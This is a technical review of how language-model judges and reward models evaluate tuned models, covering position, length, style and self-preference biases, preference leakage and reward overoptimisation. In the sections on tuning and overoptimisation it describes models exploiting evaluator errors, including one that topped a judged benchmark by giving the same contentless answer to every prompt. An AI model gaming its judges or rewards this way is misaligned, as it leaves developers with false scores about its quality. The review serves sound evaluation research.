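Norman and colleagues had newer judges compare ordinary pairs of answers in both orders. They defined position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the answer in position A. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The median flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench, which has harder questions.

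| Judge | Test–retest reliability (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |

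Test–retest reliability is the alpha between reruns of the same comparison. Qwen 3 8B had the highest value in the audit and also the strongest position bias. A rerun sends the judge the same text in the same order, so a nearly deterministic judge repeats its verdict, including any bias in it. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test–retest reliability, even though its verdicts would not depend on what the answers said.

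The reported bias of 0.192 may be too high. Without ties, each flipped pair gives the favoured position two wins instead of one, so the bias can be at most half the flip rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen 3 8B. Ties might explain the discrepancy. If the calculation counts them as verdicts, position A's share of wins falls below 50% even for an unbiased judge. Even without the bias figure, the flip rates show that answer order affected this judge. It almost never changed its verdict on a rerun, but it changed 19% of its MT-Bench verdicts and 37% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the answers swapped positions.

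A consistent judge can also agree poorly with people. The two small judges that Tiwari compared with nine human raters gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers, and the more consistent one agreed less with people. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed the scoring criteria and the reference answer from GPT-4o's prompt. Its alpha over five runs hardly changed, from 0.908 to 0.896, but the correlation of its scores with human scores dropped from 0.666 to 0.487.

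### Judging both orders

Zheng and colleagues judged every pair in both orders in their agreement study, but they also suggest randomising the order. Judging both orders turns inconsistent pairs into ties, which vary less than the chance verdicts a random order gives them. At a flip rate of 17%, this narrows the interval by about 9% but takes twice as many judge calls. Using those calls to judge twice as many prompts would narrow it by 29%. A random order is therefore the better use of money when new prompts are easy to get. Judging both orders is more useful on a fixed benchmark, where prompts can't easily be added, and it also shows how much the order biases the judge.

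Calling every inconsistent pair a tie also discards information. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% probability of being better when A comes first, but only 45% when A comes second. The written verdicts contradict each other, but the average probability that A is better is 67.5%. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two procedures with Llama 3.1 8B, which could also declare a tie. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Ties earned half a point, so the low starting figure reflects how often the two orders conflicted, and judges with fewer conflicts have less to gain from averaging.

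### Repeated runs and the judgment distribution

Reruns help more when the judge is noisier. With two possible verdicts, 1 − alpha is roughly the share of the variance that comes from rerun noise, so unlimited reruns would multiply the standard error of a win rate by about √alpha. At the 2026 audit's average alpha of 0.94, the confidence interval would shrink by only 3%. For Qwen3 32B, whose alpha is 0.563, it would shrink by 25%, from ±3.5 to ±2.6 points on 805 prompts.

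Reruns are more useful when the verdict on an individual item matters, for example in choosing training data. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run majority, and 15 on the unstable questions. But a judge's long-run verdict can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues sampled Qwen3 1.7B repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Its errors had a correlation above 0.94 from run to run, so the extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

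Haldar and Hockenmaier saw somewhat larger gains when judges checked summaries for factual consistency. The majority verdict of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run. Turning sampling off, by setting the temperature to 0, gave verdicts 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than an average single run. This setting makes results reproducible by always reporting the most probable output, which hides how close the alternatives were.

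An evaluator can read the other scores a judge might have given directly from the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 55% chance of an 8 and a 45% chance of a 9, and another answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The most probable score is 8 for both, so the answers tie, but their mean scores are 8.45 and 7.6. Wang and colleagues found that the mean was more accurate than the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompts and datasets. Most of the advantage came from ties. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on RewardBench, its most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the means identified the better answer on 72% of those.

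Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, works less well if the judge writes an explanation first. The explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning, so the probabilities cluster around a single score. For GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench, it cut the average spread from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Many providers do not release these probabilities, but an evaluator can instead sample several scores and average them, as Yamauchi and colleagues did. With five samples from GPT-4o, the correlation with human scores was 0.666 for the mean and 0.647 for the majority score, compared with 0.635 for a single score without sampling. If the judge alternates between 4 and 5, the mean can be 4.5, but the majority score must be one or the other.

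### Spending reruns where they matter

Some prompts need many repeated trials and others almost none. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each prompt, the probability that model A's answer wins. It represents the uncertainty with a Beta distribution, adding one to the first parameter for each win and one to the second for each loss. If both parameters start at 1, so that every probability is equally plausible, four wins and one loss give Beta(5, 2). The mean estimate is then 71%, and the chance that the true probability exceeds 75% is only 47%. After every result, the program selects the prompt for which another trial should most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

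The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-nano on the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions. In a single run, GPT-4o-mini won 41. After 50 trials per question, they estimated that it had a better than 75% chance of winning on 23 questions. GPT-4.1-nano had a similar advantage on about 20, and neither model won consistently on the rest. The adaptive method estimated how many questions GPT-4o-mini reliably won with less than half as many trials as cycling through all the questions required.

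The single run estimated the win rate accurately, since the repeated trials also put GPT-4o-mini at about half. Kher and colleagues conclude that a single run overstates reliability, but that is true only if someone takes all 41 wins to be dependable. Repeated trials therefore help a developer who wants to know where a tuned model is dependably better more than one who wants an overall win rate. Because each trial draws a new answer, the estimates also include variation from the tuned model's own sampling. But the researchers treat the 80 questions as fixed, so more trials cannot show how the models would compare on other questions.

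## Systematic errors: length, style and shared origin

If a judge favours long answers and tuning has made a model wordier, the model's win rate is too high in every rerun. Developers can cancel position bias by randomising the order of the answers, but they cannot randomise which model writes more, uses more headings or learned from text that the judge produced, because these are properties of the models they are comparing.

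### Length and AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares a model with a fixed opponent on 805 instructions, selected to resemble the requests people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a version in which GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the opponent's answers and acted as judge. For each instruction, the judge reads the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

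AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because people in their data also preferred longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues checked how much a model could gain just by being wordy. They ran the same models with their usual prompt, then asked them to be as concise as possible, and to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise (raw → length-controlled win rate) | Usual (raw → length-controlled) | Detailed (raw → length-controlled) |
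|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt was enough to move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own usual answers from 23% to 64%.

The second figure in each cell is the researchers' correction. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the opponent's. To calculate it, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

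P(model wins) = sigmoid( θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ )

- θ is the model's general strength relative to the opponent.
- d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so an answer one standard deviation longer gets 76% of the maximum effect and one two standard deviations longer gets 96%.
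- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the opponent, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this model's results.

The researchers first estimate γ for every instruction using all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that a new entry does not change older scores. Finally, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions.

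Suppose that for one instruction θ + ψγ is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the regression predicts a win with probability sigmoid(0.21), or 55%. If the answers were equally long, it would predict sigmoid(−0.4), or 40%.

The correction reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. A DPO-tuned Mistral model whose answers were more than twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Open models tuned on preferences fell the most, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had been benefiting from the judge's bias toward long answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but this increase has a p-value of 0.07 and could be due to chance.

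The regression estimates a model's length effect from the variation in that model's own answers, so it can confuse length with quality. If a model's longer answers are mainly the ones with more useful content, the regression attributes some of the value of that content to length, and the correction then removes it. The correction can also inflate a score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the plain regression attributed the losses to shortness and gave a corrected rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects, now part of the method, lowered this to 12.2%, which is still about three times the raw rate.

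### Length bias in newer judges

Two 2026 measurements of length bias seem to contradict each other. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023. Yang and colleagues, in their July 2026 comparison of successive judges, added the same harmless padding to answers on LLMBar. Their verbosity-bias rate, apparently the share of items on which the padding led the judge to prefer the padded answer, was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and still about 0.13 for the much more accurate MiniMax judges.

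A correlation of 0.01 and a rate of 0.13 are on different scales and come from different kinds of evidence. The audit used answers as the models wrote them, in which length and quality vary together. If longer answers are generally better, even an unbiased judge will show a positive correlation. If they are generally worse, their weaker content can mask a judge's bias toward length. The audit does not report the same correlation for the human labels as a baseline.

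Padding lengthens an answer without adding content, so any verdict based on it is an error. Padding is therefore the better test of whether length itself affects a judge. But 0.13 is a poor estimate of the effect on ordinary comparisons, because LLMBar consists of deliberately misleading pairs and tuned models do not lengthen their answers with a fixed string. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalising from their result, which rests on one judging prompt and one definition of the bias.

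Even a small effect matters when two models are close. If extra length moves 5% of verdicts from the opponent to the tuned model, the tuned model's win rate rises by 5 points.

### Style and correctness on Arena-Hard-Auto

Arena-Hard-Auto, the test on which all of Qu and colleagues' tuned models scored below their parent, consists of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. For each question, the judge compares the model's answer with an opponent's, originally the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge writes its own answer, reasons about the other two, and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, which yields 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model turns these into a score, and resampling the verdicts gives a confidence interval.

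In *Style Outweighs Substance*, the researchers changed the judge's prompt so that it also gave a verdict on five separate criteria. They then correlated each criterion with the overall score across a set of models, most of them tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. These are the averages for four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
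| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The judge gave all its verdicts in the same reply, so it may have reached an overall verdict first and then scored style to match. The top row therefore doesn't prove that style decides the verdict. "Style" is also the vaguest of the five words, which makes it the easiest to score from a general impression. Correctness had a high correlation too, since models that write well tend to be more accurate.

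The researchers' second experiment is better evidence because it changed the answers. They took the top-scoring model, a DPO-tuned Llama 3 8B that had ranked above GPT-4, altered all its answers in the same way, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Who made the change | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | GPT-4o-mini | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | The researchers | 13% |
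| Text compressed as far as possible | GPT-4o-mini | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | GPT-4o-mini | 96% |

A model with a score of 50 would drop to 43.5 if every answer contained an error, and to 2 if its tone were sarcastic. The small penalty for errors should worry developers, because a tuning method could make a model wrong far more often and still raise its score by making its tone smoother.

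The experiment does not show why errors affected the judge's verdicts so little. The judge may have detected them but given them little weight, or it may have missed them, as GPT-4 did with wrong mathematics in 2023. A reference answer would help a judge that misses errors, while one that detects but discounts them needs different instructions. The sarcasm result is less strange given that many people would also reject an obnoxious answer, but there are no human verdicts on the same edits for comparison. Compression may have removed useful content along with the padding. All of the experiment's results come from one benchmark and one small 2024 judge, which also wrote three of the four sets of edits.

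*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up by Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, including GPT-4o-mini and QwQ-32B. The researchers had a language model reformat answers without changing their meaning, then measured how far the scores moved. The effect was generally fairly large and varied considerably between judges. They also measured how much of a judge's overall verdict could not be explained by its own marks on the criteria, and this was usually a bigger problem than formatting. The result supports the earlier finding that judges apply weights they were not given. However, the judges were again old models, so it does not update that finding for current ones. The researchers also did not repeat the test with factual errors.

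They pull all scores towards a central value and add random noise, choosing the amounts so that a change such as reformatting will rarely move the result by more than a set limit. The adjusted scores correlated with the originals at 0.61 to 0.99. This exposes a judge's false confidence but cannot correct the direction of a bias. If the judge wrongly puts a well-formatted model first, shrinking every gap in the same proportion leaves that model first.

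### What developers choose and what judges choose

Judges can also be tested against real users' choices, without artificial edits. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected about 500 choices by programmers in each of three settings: code autocompletion, requested edits to existing code, and chat about code. They then asked 13 judges to predict them.

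| Setting | Best judge | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68% | 83% |
| Requested edits | 56% | 67% |
| Chat about code | 67% | 70% |

A coin toss would score 50%. The judges' figures exclude pairs on which the judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, so they overstate how well the judges did. The human figures come from only 30 examples per setting and could easily be off by 15 points. The low scores therefore show that the task is hard, but they suggest that people would do much better only on code completion.

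To find out why the judges and programmers disagreed, the researchers drew up a list of criteria, partly by hand and partly with a language model, and had a model mark which answer in each pair did better on each criterion. They fitted one logistic regression to the programmers' choices and another to each judge's choices, then compared the weights. Eight criteria had significantly different weights for judges and programmers.

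In chat, judges rewarded longer explanations of the code, while programmers preferred shorter ones and gave more weight to details specific to their problem. In code completion and editing, judges put too little weight on clarity. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which both had length correlations below 0.004 in Norman and colleagues' audit. A judge that shows no preference for length on MT-Bench can therefore still belong to a group that overvalues long explanations on another kind of task. However, the weights depend on how accurately the language model marked each criterion, and 500 examples leave them imprecise.

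### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure, since a strong model that picks its own answers 70% of the time may simply write better ones.

A simple check for self-preference is to change the judge and keep everything else fixed. Dubois and colleagues did this on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was, and 45.5% when it judged itself. Part of the increase was general leniency, because Mistral Large also gave every other model a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo did. But its own gain of 12.8 points was the largest, ahead of 9.6 for GPT-3.5 and 7.1 for Claude 3 Opus. The ranking of the models hardly depended on the judge, since the gaps between them were mostly bigger than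 the bias. Two versions of one tuned model would be closer together, so the bias could change their order.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold answer quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no other part, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against others that counted as equal, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written the pair.

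LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with 19.3% against 42.2%, a bias of 23 points against its own answers. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three did neither. Some of these models could hardly judge at all, but among the 13 that picked the clearly better answer in at least 80% of easy pairs, six favoured themselves and five favoured others. The researchers found no clear relation between a model's ability and its self-preference, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by picking the strongest judge.

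Subtracting the baseline corrects only for the judge's indecision, although the researchers say it removes general preferences for length and style. By their definition, the baseline includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. Whenever the judge is consistent, exactly one of the two counts, so the baseline is always half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts. A judge that favors bulleted lists and also writes them will therefore appear to favor its own answers, even if it would rate the same lists just as highly from another model.

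That distinction makes little difference to most evaluations, because the win rate is wrong either way, but it does affect which remedies can work. Hiding the author's identity cannot help if the judge is responding to a style. Yang, Hu and colleagues instead had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. LongCat's fell by 70%, while the other three models' fell by only about 10 to 20%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

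The measure also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini, which labelled the answers as equal or unequal. If both underrate something that LongCat does well, LongCat's correct verdicts will look like bias. Three human experts agreed with the labels on 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

### Preference leakage

A judge may favour another model that it helped to train. Developers often have a strong model write the training answers or choose the preferred ones, and then use the same model to evaluate the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this bias in *Preference Leakage*. They identify three relations between the judge and the model that produced the data: the two are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family, such as two sizes of GPT.

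In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, called the student, on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with the models that wrote the training data as judges.

To see how the leakage score works, suppose GPT-4o as judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini as judge gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above it. The researchers make the same calculation for Gemini and its student, and the leakage score is the mean of the two percentages. If both judges gave each student the same win rate, the score would be zero, however good or bad the students were.

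| Pair of data producers and judges | Student: Mistral 7B | Student: Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The figures in the table are averages of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Later work often quotes a leakage of about 24% when the judge and the data producer are the same model, which is the top left figure. The average of all six figures is 15%. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) quote the 24% figure alongside Li and colleagues' result of 3 to 9% for models that only share a family.

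The score can only detect a bias on which the two judges differ, so the reassuring result in the bottom row does not rule out a bias they share. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 prefer the same kind of answer, each will favour the other's student as much as its own, and the score will be near zero even if both students have an unfair advantage over a model trained on human writing.

The leakage grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge. Within a model family, the smallest students had the highest leakage scores. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model learns mostly the surface of its teacher's answers, such as their format, because it cannot learn much else. This is a problem for research on tuning methods, which relies heavily on small models. Leakage is also hard for outsiders to detect, because most developers do not disclose their training data.

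### How tuning enlarges a small bias

A bias that hardly matters when a judge compares two unrelated models can have a large effect once developers train a model on similar verdicts. Training reinforces whatever earns a higher rating, whether or not it makes the answer better.

The size of the effect follows from the formula for the best possible tuned model, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β). Suppose the annotator, the model that rates the training answers, adds 0.2 to the reward r when an answer ends with a useless summary. By the Bradley–Terry model, it then prefers the answer with the summary in sigmoid(0.2) = 55% of otherwise equal pairs, a bias few audits would detect. But if β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a summary by e², or about 7.4. A model that added a summary to 20% of its answers before tuning adds one to 65% afterwards.

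If the evaluation judge has the same slight preference, it will give the tuned model a win rate of about 52% against its parent, although none of the answers has improved. With ten independent features of this kind, the win rate is about 70%. Real training usually stops short of the theoretical optimum, so these numbers show the direction of the effect and how it adds up, but are not a forecast. Training exploits the errors of a reward model in the same way. Tsai and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a model topped a judged benchmark by giving the same answer, with no useful content, to every prompt.

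The calculation assumes that the annotator and the evaluation judge share the bias. If summaries don't affect the judge's verdicts, the tuned model gains nothing from them, and if the judge penalizes them, the tuned model's win rate falls. If one model fills both roles, the assumption holds for every bias that model has, including those nobody has thought to measure. Length control can remove only the part of the gain that is due to length.

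### The Direct Nash Optimization study

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that length, self-preference and leakage could all have affected the results of their November 2026 study. They used Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which in theory aims for a model that no other model beats in more than half of comparisons, but in practice is several rounds of DPO with new data in each. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In each round, the current model wrote five answers to every prompt, and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6. An answer with at least 5 points became the preferred half of a training pair, and one at least 2 points lower became the rejected half.

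The researchers relaxed this rule to a lead of one point when the model's own answer beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. They therefore had to correct for self-preference before training began.

For the evaluation they used AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4o was also the opponent in the comparisons below.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
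|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| After round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| After round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| After round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| After round 3, with Llama 3.1 70B as annotator | 40.1% | 47.5% | 3,185 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untuned | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |

The raw win rate rose by 12.8 points, about five times the standard error of the difference, which is too large a gain to attribute to the choice of prompts. The researchers trained each version only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and they treat differences of a few points between versions as only suggestive.

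Length explains some of the gain, but probably not all of it. The answers grew by 69%, and the rating instructions did not control for length. With Mistral 7B as the starting model, the answers grew to more than five times their original length. The length-controlled win rate still rose in every round for both models. Tsai and colleagues say this rise is consistent with more informative answers but does not prove that the answers became more informative, since length control is only a statistical adjustment. They also note that the length-controlled win rate's high correlation with Chatbot Arena applies to AlpacaEval's standard judge and opponent, both of which they replaced.

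Leakage is harder to rule out. If GPT-4o favoured this model as strongly as it favoured its Mistral student in Li and colleagues' experiment, a win rate of 45.3% would correspond to about 28% from an unrelated judge, which is below the untuned model's win rate. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues' students learned by copying whole answers, whereas this model learned from choices that often involved only its own answers. The opponent was also GPT-4o itself, so self-preference would have counted against the tuned model. The calculation shows only that leakage could be large enough to account for the result.

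When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the model kept 62% of its length-controlled gain against GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's ratings cannot account for the whole improvement. It kept only 45% against an older opponent, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The rest of the gain may have been lost because GPT-4o rates more accurately, or because its ratings had trained the model to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly. The researchers also did not record which model wrote the sixth answer in these runs, so GPT-4o's text may still have been in the training data. They conclude only that the rating step does not require a proprietary model.

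They are just as careful about their most striking result, that the tuned 8B model outscored a model from the same family almost nine times its size. They do not count this as evidence of a better algorithm, because another tuning method, SimPO, had already put a Llama 3 8B model above its 70B relative on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard. Every comparison in the study, including those against the older opponent, used GPT-4o as the judge. A second judge unconnected to GPT-4o could have scored the same stored answers at little extra cost.

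## Reward models as evaluators

A reward model can provide a second evaluation of a tuned model's stored answers with little compute. It gives each answer a single number, usually without generating text. But developers often tune models to raise a reward model's score, or train them on labels from the same source as the reward model's, so a high score may show only that the tuning worked.

### Comparing two models by score

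To compare a tuned model B with its parent A, the evaluator takes prompts that played no part in training, scores both models' answers, and subtracts A's score from B's on each prompt. The result is either the mean difference or the share of prompts on which B scores higher. These two summaries can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | A's score | B's score | Difference | Predicted chance that people prefer B |
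|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | +0.3 | 57% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 60% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | +0.3 | 57% |
| 5 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 | 2% |

B scores higher on 80% of the prompts, but its mean is 0.56 lower because one of its answers scored very badly. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each difference into the probability that people prefer B's answer. These probabilities average 46%, so if the reward model is right, people would slightly prefer A overall. The 80% figure is misleading because it counts four near-ties as full wins.

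The evaluator should read the fifth answer before choosing between the mean and the share. If the answer contains dangerous advice, the mean is a useful warning. If its score merely reflects an unusual format, the mean is wrong and the share is more trustworthy.

Scores from different reward models are not comparable, because each model has its own zero point and scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, scored pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she". The average gap per occupation was about 27 points for the reward model Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 points for ArmoRM. Most of that difference comes from the scales, not the strength of the bias. A report that tuning "raised the reward by 0.5" therefore means little without the reward model's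 name and the spread of its scores. The share of prompts on which one model's response scores higher than another's avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

### Advantages and costs

A reward model that scores answers one at a time has no position bias, because it never sees two answers in a particular order. It also needs far fewer evaluations. Twenty models answering 500 prompts produce 10,000 answers to score, whereas a prompted judge comparing every pair of models would have to give 95,000 verdicts. The old scores remain usable when a new model is added.

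The scores are also nearly repeatable, since the model does not sample its output and anyone can keep a copy of an open model's weights, but small numerical differences remain. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical text with a different batch size, between 2% and 20% of the choices between the pronoun sentences changed. Most of the choices that changed were close to begin with, but many comparisons between two versions of one tuned model are also close.

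An ordinary reward model does not explain its scores or take instructions. A developer can ask a prompted judge to ignore length or check a calculation, but an ordinary reward model applies whatever it learned in training. Some newer reward models, including those in *EnGRICH* (2026), generate text, which makes them more like prompted judges.

A reward model can also fail on text unlike its training data. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether INF-ORM-70B, a highly ranked reward model, scored morally acceptable actions higher than unacceptable ones. It ranked only 39% of closely matched pairs correctly when the prompt was a fixed yes-or-no question and the answer was a description of the action. They then kept the same actions but changed the prompt to ask for a description of an acceptable action, so that the text made sense as a conversation, and the model ranked 99.6% correctly.

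### Over-optimisation

If a developer tunes a model against a reward model for long enough, the reward score can keep rising while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first careful measurements of this effect, called overoptimisation. Measuring it with people would have taken too many labels, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them.

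They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

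best-of-n: gain = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (α − β log d)

α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain later. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than before optimisation. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

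Noise is part of the explanation. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus random error, and both vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, because half of its lead is random error. This explains why the gap between the proxy and gold scores grows, but not why the gold score falls, since quality would still rise by half a point for every point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues infer that there must be another cause. Strong optimisation may lead to unusual answers on which the proxy is wrong in a consistent direction.

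A developer who used the proxy to compare successive versions of a model would pick the last one, even if an earlier one was better. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did not solve this. When the researchers varied the penalty's strength in separate experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

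The gold score came from another reward model, so the experiment could not show directly that people would find the answers worse. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, instead used tasks whose answers a program can check. They had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to each problem. On one set of coding problems, many reward models chose worse programs as the number of candidates grew.

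More preference data delays the decline, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached with best-of-n sampling. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

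√( min( log M, K ) )

By this rule, 500 times as much data increases the largest possible gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, but both curves flatten quickly. The rule also implies that moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement once K exceeds about log M.

DPO still has this problem, even though it omits the reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rafailov and others that found the same rise and fall in models tuned directly on preference pairs. They also cite evidence that using several reward models together helps, including a study by Eisenstein and others that found it reduces the exploitation of reward-model errors but does not eliminate it.

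### Tests of reward models

Researchers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the better answer a higher score. RewardBench, which Lambert and others released in 2024, has 2,985 prompts with two answers each. The pairs cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and many come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The test has become too easy, with INF-ORM-70B scoring 95.0% and the 21 prompted judges in Norman and colleagues' 2026 audit matching between 83% and 96% of the labels. The dataset lists the correct answer first in every pair. That does not affect a reward model that scores each answer alone, but a prompted judge could get full marks by always choosing the first answer, so Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order.

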